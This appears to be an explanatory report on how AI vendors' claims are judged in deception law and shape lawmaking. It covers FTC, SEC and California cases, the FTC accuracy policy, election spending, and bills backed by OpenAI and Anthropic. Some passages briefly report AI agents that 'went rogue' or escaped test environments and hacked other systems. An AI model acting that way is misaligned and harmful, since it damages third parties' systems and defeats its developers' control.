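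The evidence doesn't fully support either the view that these warnings are a sales pitch or the view that they are sincere. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. On the other hand, The New Republic argues that Amodei's proposed remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, are too modest for someone who thinks AI may destabilize civilization within a year or two.

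The fact that AI companies keep building doesn't help settle whether their warnings are sincere, because a cynic would continue, and so would a sincere person who thinks less careful rivals would otherwise get there first. Repeated resignations also change who speaks for a laboratory, since the people least convinced by that reasoning are the most likely to leave.

A laboratory could send a much stronger signal by keeping a finished model off the market for a year while its rivals sold theirs. If staff concerns led to such a delay, it would be hard to explain as advertising unless the company publicized it throughout the year.

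### Do catastrophic warnings distract people?

Bender's charge that these warnings are a distraction doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It has roots in an old rivalry between researchers who study AI's present harms, usually called AI ethics, and those who study how advanced systems might escape control, usually called AI safety. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that the two communities "despise each other".

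*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, a 2025 paper by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports experiments in which extinction warnings did not reduce concern about present harms. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, and others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but in every condition people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

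So worrying about extinction doesn't seem to leave a person less worried about other problems. The samples were large enough that the researchers would probably have detected a big effect, but these experiments, like the others on AI messages, measured reactions in a single sitting.

The distraction could also happen in institutions, which do have limited time. If a legislative committee has ten hearing days in a session and gives four to superintelligence, it has six left for biased hiring software and other present harms, even if its members are as worried about bias as before. The warnings might equally persuade the committee to hold fifteen hearings. Hoes and Gilardi's design could not detect either effect. Researchers could look for both by comparing the number of news stories, hearings and bills on present harms in the months before and after 8 September 2026, when Coxon's post suddenly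 drew attention to extinction among people who had mostly ignored it.

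## Deception cases against AI vendors

Deception cases against AI vendors usually concern specific claims, such as what a product does, how accurate it is or when it will be available. Courts seldom have to decide whether a warning of catastrophe was sincere. A lawsuit can bring out documents and testimony that outsiders would otherwise never see, though most cases settle before that happens.

### What makes an advertisement deceptive

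The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US regulator of advertising, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a policy statement that the FTC (1983) sent to Congress, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone or that any customer was misled.

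The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves. Accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

Puffery usually doesn't count as deception, because ordinary consumers don't take it seriously. But one company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" lost that defence because the phrase added weight to its other, grossly exaggerated claims. By the same reasoning, the word "magic" in an AI advertisement is probably safe by itself but riskier next to a claim like "10x more efficient".

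The FTC also said it would think carefully before suing over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because sellers who depend on repeat purchases have little reason to lie about them. This policy applies the reasoning behind credence goods to enforcement priorities.

The FTC (1984) set out a second duty a year later. Advertisers must have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before they make it. A company that says "tests prove" a claim must have those tests. For other claims, the evidence required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do and the cost of checking it. A vendor that advertises 95% accuracy without a reasonable basis has broken the law even if a later test finds 96%, although the FTC says that suing in such a case would often be inappropriate. The rule suits a technology that improves quickly, because it depends on the evidence vendors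 had when they made the claim.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general writing, little better than chance, and that its developers had trained the model mainly to recognize academic text.

### Statements to investors

Shareholders who sue over a false statement usually do so under Rule 10b-5, a securities regulation. They have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would consider important, and that the shareholders relied on the statement and lost money as a result. They also need facts that point strongly to intent before they can demand the company's documents. These requirements make shareholder suits harder to win than an FTC case about the same product.

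In March 2024 the SEC brought its first cases over AI washing, or exaggerated claims about the use of AI, under its rules for investment advisers. Delphia, a Toronto firm, had told clients that its AI used their spending and social media data to pick investments. The SEC found that it did not, and that the firm had admitted this to examiners in 2021 but kept making similar claims. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not back up the description. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither firm admitted or denied the findings. The SEC doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on a false statement, and negligence is enough to make an investment adviser liable.

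Prosecutors have brought criminal charges over larger sums. *Criminally Overhyped* (Hodge, 2026) describes the case of Albert Saniger, whose shopping app Nate supposedly completed purchases without human help. In April 2025, prosecutors accused him of trying to defraud investors of $40 million and said the app's level of automation was effectively zero. Hundreds of workers in the Philippines processed the orders by hand.

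When a company claims to use AI but has none, the case is fairly simple, because an investigator can ask to see the AI. Weiner (2026), in *Inflated AI claims are under fire*, writes that newer disputes often concern a company that does use AI, but whose investors doubt that it raises revenue or profit. Weiner, who heads a law firm's securities litigation practice in North America, cites 51 AI-related class actions by investors in five years, most of them alleging exaggeration. One followed a 30% fall in the shares of the data company Innodata, after a short seller accused it of overstating the role of AI in its business. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so they have an incentive both to expose exaggeration and to overstate it.

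### The "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay, a company that began by helping people contest parking tickets, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". It told customers they could sue for assault without a lawyer and produce valid legal documents in no time. The FTC alleged in September 2024 that DoNotPay had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

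The FTC needed to prove only that DoNotPay had no evidence that its legal documents were good, not that they were bad. The company agreed to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it can support the claim. It did not admit wrongdoing. The service is a typical credence good, since customers who could tell a sound contract from a faulty one would have less need for it.

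### Advertising that claimed to eavesdrop

Cox Media Group, an American broadcaster with a marketing business, and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, sold a service called Active Listening. They told small businesses that AI could pick up conversations near phones, smart televisions and smart speakers, identify people who were ready to buy something, and send them local advertisements. PPC Land (2026) reports that no such capability existed. Customers got email lists that the firms had bought from data brokers and resold at a markup, and the lists were often for the wrong areas.

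Cox's overclaim made its product sound sinister as well as powerful. The news site 404 Media reported on the company's marketing in December 2023, and the site's later story about a leaked sales presentation spread widely. Many people already suspected that their phones listen to them, and Cox was boasting about doing it. Reporters described the sales pitch accurately, but the danger didn't exist. This was a case of criti-hype, in which a vendor trying to impress potential customers misled readers who took its pitch as proof of surveillance.

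The firms also claimed that consumers had agreed to the listening. The FTC replied that clicking through mandatory terms of service is not consent to something so invasive, and that the service would have broken the law if it had worked. Under orders the agency finalized in August 2026, the three firms must pay a total of $930,000 (MLex, *US FTC finalizes orders with Cox, two other firms*, 2026), including $880,000 from Cox. The firms neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

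Such sums are small partly because the FTC cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It can seek more than $50,000 per violation once a company breaks an order, and its orders typically last 20 years. The threat of fines therefore does much less to deter a start-up that expects to be sold or bankrupt within three years than a company already under an order.

### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

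In 2015 Tesla introduced Autopilot, which steers a car within its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead while the driver watches the road. In October 2016 Tesla began selling an option called Full Self-Driving Capability and said its new cars had all the hardware they would need to drive themselves. A promotional video that month opened with the statement that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, who led the Autopilot software team, testified that the car in the video had followed a route mapped in advance, and that the video did not show what customers could then buy.

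Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, repeatedly predicted that full autonomy was about a year away. In January 2025 he acknowledged that the company would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had paid for Full Self-Driving.

Surveys can help show whether the names misled people. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by car insurers, gave more than 2,000 drivers the names of five driver-assistance systems and no other information. About 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. About 6% thought they could take a nap while using it, compared with 3% for the others. Respondents had probably heard of Tesla's system, so their answers may reflect its reputation as well as its name.

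Drivers seem to learn what to expect of a driver-assistance system from the way it behaves as well as from its name. In a 2022 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey of about 600 regular users, 42% of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 53% of General Motors' Super Cruise users and 12% of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist users. Super Cruise has a less suggestive name than Autopilot, but it allows hands-free driving on some roads.

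California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in July 2022 of falsely advertising its driver-assistance features through names such as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla answered that it told drivers to stay attentive, and that the department had known about the names for years without objecting. The department argued that the disclaimers contradicted the names and did not correct the misleading impression they gave. The FTC takes a similar view of small print. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was misleading. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department put the manufacturing suspension on hold and said it would suspend sales if Tesla did not fix its marketing by a deadline.

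Tesla had already renamed the more expensive product Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In January 2026 it dropped Autopilot as a product in the United States, and in February the department said Tesla had done enough to avoid a suspension. Tesla then went to court to have the finding overturned. Tesla had used the Autopilot name for a decade but gave it up within two months of a threat to its sales in its largest American market, which suggests that it cares much more about losing a licence than about paying a fine.

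Private lawsuits over the same technology had mixed results. In September 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a Tesla shareholder lawsuit, finding that some of the disputed statements were about future plans and that the shareholders had not shown that Musk knew others were false. In August 2025 another judge in the same court let California buyers of Full Self-Driving sue as a group. That month a Miami jury awarded $243 million against Tesla over a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot killed a young woman while reaching for his dropped phone. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla's marketing encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. The jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver, and Tesla said it would appeal.

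### Apple's delayed Siri

In June 2024 Apple announced a version of its voice assistant, Siri, that could draw on a user's messages and calendar and act inside other apps. It advertised these abilities to promote the iPhone 16, which went on sale that September. In one television advertisement, the actor Bella Ramsey asks Siri for the name of a man from a meeting at a café a couple of months earlier, and Siri gives it, which it could not do on any iPhone then on sale.

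In March 2025 Apple said the features would take longer than it had thought and withdrew the advertisement. Buyers sued within two weeks. In April the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's watchdog, found Apple's claim that its AI features were "available now" misleading, because several arrived only in later updates and the footnote saying so was not prominent enough. In 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle the buyers' lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing.

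Apple may well have believed in 2024 that it would deliver the feature on time. That would matter in a shareholder case but much less in a consumer case, because a buyer who chose a phone for a feature it lacked lost money either way. Apple's settlement was by far the largest payment in any of these AI advertising cases, and it came from a private class action rather than a regulator's case.

### Rytr and the "suppression of accuracy"

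Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that subscribers could use it to flood websites with fake reviews, and it issued an order barring the company from offering the feature. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation.

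The Rytr reversal didn't end action against overclaiming. Ferguson had voted for the DoNotPay case, and the Workado and Cox orders became final under his leadership. Those companies made false or unsupported claims about their own products, while the case against Rytr was that it supplied a tool other people might misuse.

The FTC then proposed a much wider theory of deception in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which it drafted on President Trump's orders and opened for comment until 31 July. The agency reasons that because vendors advertise their models as accurate and useful, users reasonably expect the best answer the technology can give. A vendor that secretly steers answers towards an ideological goal would therefore deceive them, even if it did so to comply with a state law.

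According to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, the FTC generally doesn't object to hallucinations, because they result from the limits of the technology. Vendors could also protect themselves with a prominent disclosure. Moriarty (2026) points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the legal argument covers companies' claims about their models, not the models' outputs. A company could build an openly left-wing chatbot if it didn't promise otherwise.

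The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 colleagues from other jurisdictions objected that no model is neutral to begin with. Developers shape a model's answers when they choose training data, fine-tune the model and stop it from helping people build weapons. Correcting a bias in the data can also make a model more accurate. They added that only Congress or the courts, not a policy statement, can declare a state law void.

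Others objected that the FTC had no evidence of what people expect. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) noted that the FTC cited no survey or complaint data, though it requires advertisers to substantiate their own claims. They also pointed out that xAI and Anthropic make different promises, since xAI sells Grok as "truth-seeking" while Anthropic calls Claude "safe, accurate, and secure". Sayyed (2026) noted that, legally, the FTC needs outside evidence that consumers understood an implied claim the way it alleges, unless that claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself.

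The most damaging objection seems to be Quinnipiac's finding that few Americans usually trust AI-generated information, which is hard to reconcile with a general expectation of accuracy. People might still expect that nobody is deliberately tampering with the answers, but the FTC would have to ask them whether they do.

Several critics raised free speech concerns. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) notes that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" as false advertising, because it would have had to judge the news itself. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the R Street Institute shares the agency's worry about a patchwork of state laws but opposes federal policing of what AI systems say.

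The theory could also cover commercial steering, which vendors have a clearer motive to practise. Moriarty suggests that users may reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products in their interest, not a paying advertiser's. If so, a vendor that favours sponsors would have to disclose it.

### Which vendors get sued

TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, counted thirteen AI cases on the FTC's website in March. Apparently no court had decided any of them on the merits. A settlement without an admission leaves the public with the regulator's allegations and no finding that they are true. The allegations are still decent evidence, because investigators can obtain internal documents and a company rarely accepts 20 years of oversight over baseless claims. But a small firm may settle because a trial would cost more than the penalty.

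Most of the companies were small, but this doesn't show that small firms exaggerate more. Start-ups tend to make blunt, checkable promises, while a large company's lawyers can turn the same promise into puffery or attach a footnote. Large vendors also have more test results to offer as a reasonable basis for their claims. When they do overreach, the matter may go no further than the industry's watchdog, as happened with Microsoft's productivity claims for Copilot. According to Hodge, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung all revised or withdrew AI claims after the watchdog's inquiries. The watchdog can't fine anyone, so these corrections cost the companies little.

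### Boasts and omissions

Under American law, it is much easier to challenge a vendor for false boasts than for leaving out risks. The FTC treats an omission as deceptive mainly when it makes something else the seller said or implied misleading. In a 1984 case about tractors whose hot fuel could spray onto the driver, the agency declined to treat pure silence as deception because it feared the theory would have no limit. It relied instead on its separate power over unfair practices. The Supreme Court ruled similarly for investors in 2024, holding in *Macquarie v. Moab* that silence alone does not violate the main part of Rule 10b-5, though a half-truth does.

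Vendors' reassurances are easier to challenge as deceptive than their silence. The attorneys general of Utah, Texas and Arkansas have sued Snap, which owns Snapchat, for calling its My AI chatbot safe and age-appropriate when it allegedly advised teenagers on hiding alcohol and drugs from their parents. A deception claim would have been harder to bring if Snap had said nothing about safety. Vendors whose chatbots stopped telling patients that they are not doctors are also harder to sue for deception, because dropping a warning is not a false statement.

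European consumer law treats omitting information that an average consumer needs as misleading in itself. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a case against DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot can invent answers. It closed the case after the company made binding commitments to improve its warnings. DeepSeek paid no fine, but the case dealt directly with a risk that the vendor had played down, which the FTC's cases rarely do.

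Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025 over a different omission. Microsoft had added Copilot to its household office subscriptions and raised the price, by 45% for the personal plan. The regulator alleged that Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers to accept the increase or cancel, and did not mention a cheaper plan without Copilot that customers could find only by starting to cancel. Microsoft apologized and offered refunds. Vendors like to cite the number of paying users as evidence of demand, and that number would include customers who paid for Copilot because they saw no alternative.

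## How vendors' claims enter lawmaking

Deception law governs what vendors tell customers and investors. It doesn't require a company to lobby for the rules it praises in public, and the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government. Outsiders have to compare a vendor's speeches with its letters, draft bills and political donations to find out whether its public and private positions match.

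Official lobbying records are of limited use for tracing how vendors' claims enter lawmaking. American companies report how much they spend on federal lobbying, which issues they raise and which agencies they contact, but not what they ask for. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, but the filings don't show what it wanted. Better evidence comes from leaks and freedom of information requests.

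### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke licences. Five weeks later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) included documents from the European Commission about the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, then in draft.

In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on which systems the law should class as "high risk", a label that brings strict duties on transparency and human oversight. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, but it conceded that people could use the model in high-risk ways. It asked the EU to drop an amendment that would have classed systems as high risk if people could mistake their text or images for human work. It also wanted to exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job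 description.

OpenAI got both changes in the version the European Parliament approved in June 2023. The law the EU adopted in 2024 still exempts many systems that don't materially influence a decision, and it puts general-purpose models in a separate category, with extra duties for the most powerful.

Perrigo's documents don't quite show OpenAI taking opposite positions at the same time. OpenAI sent its paper eight months before the Senate hearing and two months before it released ChatGPT, so its position may have changed. A company can also want licences for future systems and lighter rules for present ones without contradiction. But Altman was not asking Europe for strict rules in 2023 either. In the month of the hearing, he said that OpenAI might "cease operating" there if it could not comply with the Act, and then withdrew the remark.

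### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down completely, and they could have been held liable in court for catastrophic harm.

OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter, the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should regulate such models. Anthropic first asked for amendments. After the legislature made some of them, its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and not by how people used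 them.

On 7 December 2026, Anthropic CEO Amodei described his role in shaping an AI bill. According to the Chinese financial news report *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (华尔街见闻, 2026), he had thought a veto almost certain unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral. He said he drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote most of Anthropic's letter on amendments and telephoned the governor. Critics asked why the head of a private company was designing laws.

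In 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, and Amodei says the company then pushed for stronger laws in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on independent evaluation and audits of AI systems. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that neither includes the shutdown requirement from SB 1047.

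OpenAI announced its support for those two bills, and two others, on the same day. It had not endorsed some of them before, and said it had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen" (quoted in ThePrint). A company gives up almost nothing by endorsing a bill on the day it is signed. But OpenAI had asked California for more regulation two weeks earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), so the change was not only for show.

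### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 and opposes rules that it thinks would hold back AI. According to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), it has received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders. It says it wants a "national regulatory framework", a phrase that NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Two attempts to do that failed in Congress in 2025.

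Public First Action, a nonprofit on the other side, campaigns for AI safety rules. It said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic has given it a total of $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the group from spending this money on elections. The condition has limited force because money is interchangeable. A group with $20 million restricted to policy work and $60 million without restrictions, for example, can pay for all its policy work from the first pot and spend the whole of the second on candidates.

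Meta set up its own committees, including one with $45 million and another with $20 million. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a spending tracker, describes both as dormant.

The two networks' advertisements told voters little about AI or what either side wanted Congress to do. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded an advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Committees funded by Public First Action ran similar advertisements.

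WIRED reported, in *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*, that marketing agencies acting on behalf of Build American AI, Leading the Future's sister organization, offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. Sample scripts included warnings that China might obtain children's personal data and take American jobs.

According to Sledge's analysis of election filings, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that for or against one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI safety law. Leading the Future opposed him, Public First's committees backed him, and he lost in June.

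The industry's networks then put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in hand in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the committees had realized how unpopular AI had become. Most of the Republicans they backed lost in November, including their biggest bet, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. These losses suggest that donors got less for their money than they hoped, but they aren't a verdict on AI policy, because candidates lose for many reasons.

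OpenAI says that no outside political group speaks for it and that the Brockmans gave their money in a personal capacity. But Inc. (2026) reports that employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about Leading the Future at a meeting in May, and that some gave money to the opposing side.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework under which governments could block dangerous AI deployments. It also told Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar (2026). On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress.

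Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws.

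Critics compared Anthropic's bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators to assess the laboratories. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that Anthropic's bill would let evaluators certify themselves and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for them. The bill would also have required the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of letting it run. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, argued that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is now.

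Hashim did find improvements on the FRONTIER Act, such as the provisions on companies' security. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made the draft harmful on balance.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that lawmakers had asked to see what the company's framework would look like as a bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his statement. Cimino said that the damage threshold came directly from California law, that a power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, and that the company would revise the wording on state laws. In December, Amodei took responsibility for mistakes in the process. He admitted that he had never read the text, because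 it was not a serious attempt to pass a law.

That explanation accounts for the careless wording better than it does for the limits on blocking. Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress, reported that three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, the company wanted AI developers to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department lasting power to seek injunctions. The story relies on unnamed sources, but if it is right, Anthropic opposed a strong blocking power in the senators' bill too, so its own bill probably reflected its real position on that point.

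Anthropic had a recent reason to fear that power. After its Mythos and Fable 5 models raised concerns about hacking, the White House ordered it under export control law to cut off foreign users. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone to avoid breaking the order, according to the American Action Forum. After that, it could sincerely believe that courts should check the government, and could also profit if they did.

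### A limit on AI's abilities

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Brockman made this proposal while still one of the largest donors to a committee that opposes regulating AI. The positions can coexist because he was asking for an agreement among laboratories, which might or might not become law.

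OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next)

Suppose a model reads a four-word passage and gives the right words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, and people can be compared with models by having them predict the same words.

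Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on perplexity would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so a laboratory could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

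Any yardstick would restrict some laboratories sooner than others, so each has a commercial interest in which one is chosen. Kaplan's objection holds regardless of who makes it, because it concerns how models learn. OpenAI's offer is harder to interpret. It requires nothing of the company until its rivals accept, so a company that expected them to refuse could make it safely. But a sincere company that feared being overtaken would also make its offer conditional.

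### The same technology, different requests

OpenAI's requests to governments have changed with its descriptions of AI.

| Date | What OpenAI said about AI | What it asked for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2022 | GPT-3 is not high-risk by itself | Lighter duties in the EU |
| May 2023 | The most powerful systems could do serious harm | A US licensing agency |
| October 2025 | The US needs far more computing and electricity to stay ahead of China | Tax credits for data centres |
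| June 2026 | The government should test for cyber and biological dangers | More money for testing, but no approval before release |
| September 2026 | AI could accelerate its own development | Mandatory national safety rules |

The last two requests came three months apart. Before Altman's visit to Washington in early June, OpenAI said he would argue against requiring developers to get government approval for new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). By 29 July, after two of the company's agents had gone rogue, he supported legislation to slow AI development (Semafor, *Altman says he supports AI regulation*, 2026). In September Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", as Shah (2026) reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The incidents may have changed the company's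 mind, or convinced it that rules were coming and it should help write them.

Claims that AI is powerful can support opposite requests to lawmakers. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder who funds Leading the Future, accused Bores of trying to "make us lose to China", according to Common Dreams. He argued that AI matters too much for states to slow it down. In 2023, Altman had argued that AI was dangerous enough to license. Neither request shows bad faith, since governments both subsidize and license nuclear power. In April 2026, OpenAI used the prospect of superintelligence to argue for a new "New Deal". Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

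Modest claims about AI systems help vendors argue for exemptions. OpenAI was arguably right that GPT-3 was not very dangerous, but the EU was writing a law that would also cover later models, and OpenAI released GPT-4 within six months of sending the EU its paper.

A dispute over another exemption may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, over agents that had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

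Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, but that exclusion doesn't apply to "testing in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer is acting in the real world, but the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned these break-ins. The Commission's case could depend on which reading the courts accept and on whether the models involved were already on sale in some form.

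### Influence and access

Meetings and donations are evidence of access. To show influence, researchers need evidence that lawmakers did something they would not otherwise have done.

Comparing the wording of a vendor's requests with the wording of a law is a good first step in tracing the vendor's influence. OpenAI asked for an amendment to be removed, and it was. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told the journalist Billy Perrigo, "They got what they asked for". But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems. A fairer test would list everything a vendor requested and compare how often lawmakers accepted the requests it made alone with how often they accepted those that many others also made. If lawmakers accepted one in ten of the vendor's solo requests and three in four of the shared ones, the vendor's own influence would look small.

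Shared wording can also mislead readers about who copied whom. Anthropic took its threshold of $1 billion or 50 people from California, but if Congress adopts the same numbers, it may seem to have taken them from Anthropic.

SB 1047 offers clearer evidence. After Anthropic requested both changes in a July 2024 letter, the legislature dropped a planned new state agency and restricted the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had influenced the bill's text, but the governor vetoed it. If Punchbowl's sources are right, the paused Senate bill is stronger evidence, because the senators stopped when one company disagreed.

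A capability claim can also change policy in ways the vendor didn't choose. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" in Washington after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, in which Trump administration officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI for months began to take them seriously. The administration then restricted Anthropic's models.

Surveys could show whether officials absorb vendors' claims, but the best one covers only local government. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the attention it drew is a more likely cause than lobbying, since most of the industry was asking for lighter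 rules. Hatz and colleagues didn't ask officials where they got their information. A survey that did, and that included state legislators and congressional staff, would be much more useful.

### The case for listening to vendors

Lawmakers often need what vendors know. In the same survey, 52% of officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30% felt adequately informed. OpenAI says it wrote its 2022 paper at the request of European policymakers. One Commission official complained to Perrigo that, at an earlier meeting, the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". Congressional offices asked Anthropic for legislative text. A lawmaker who refuses to hear from the laboratories may write a rule that is impossible to follow or one that is easy to evade, such as a limit on perplexity alone.

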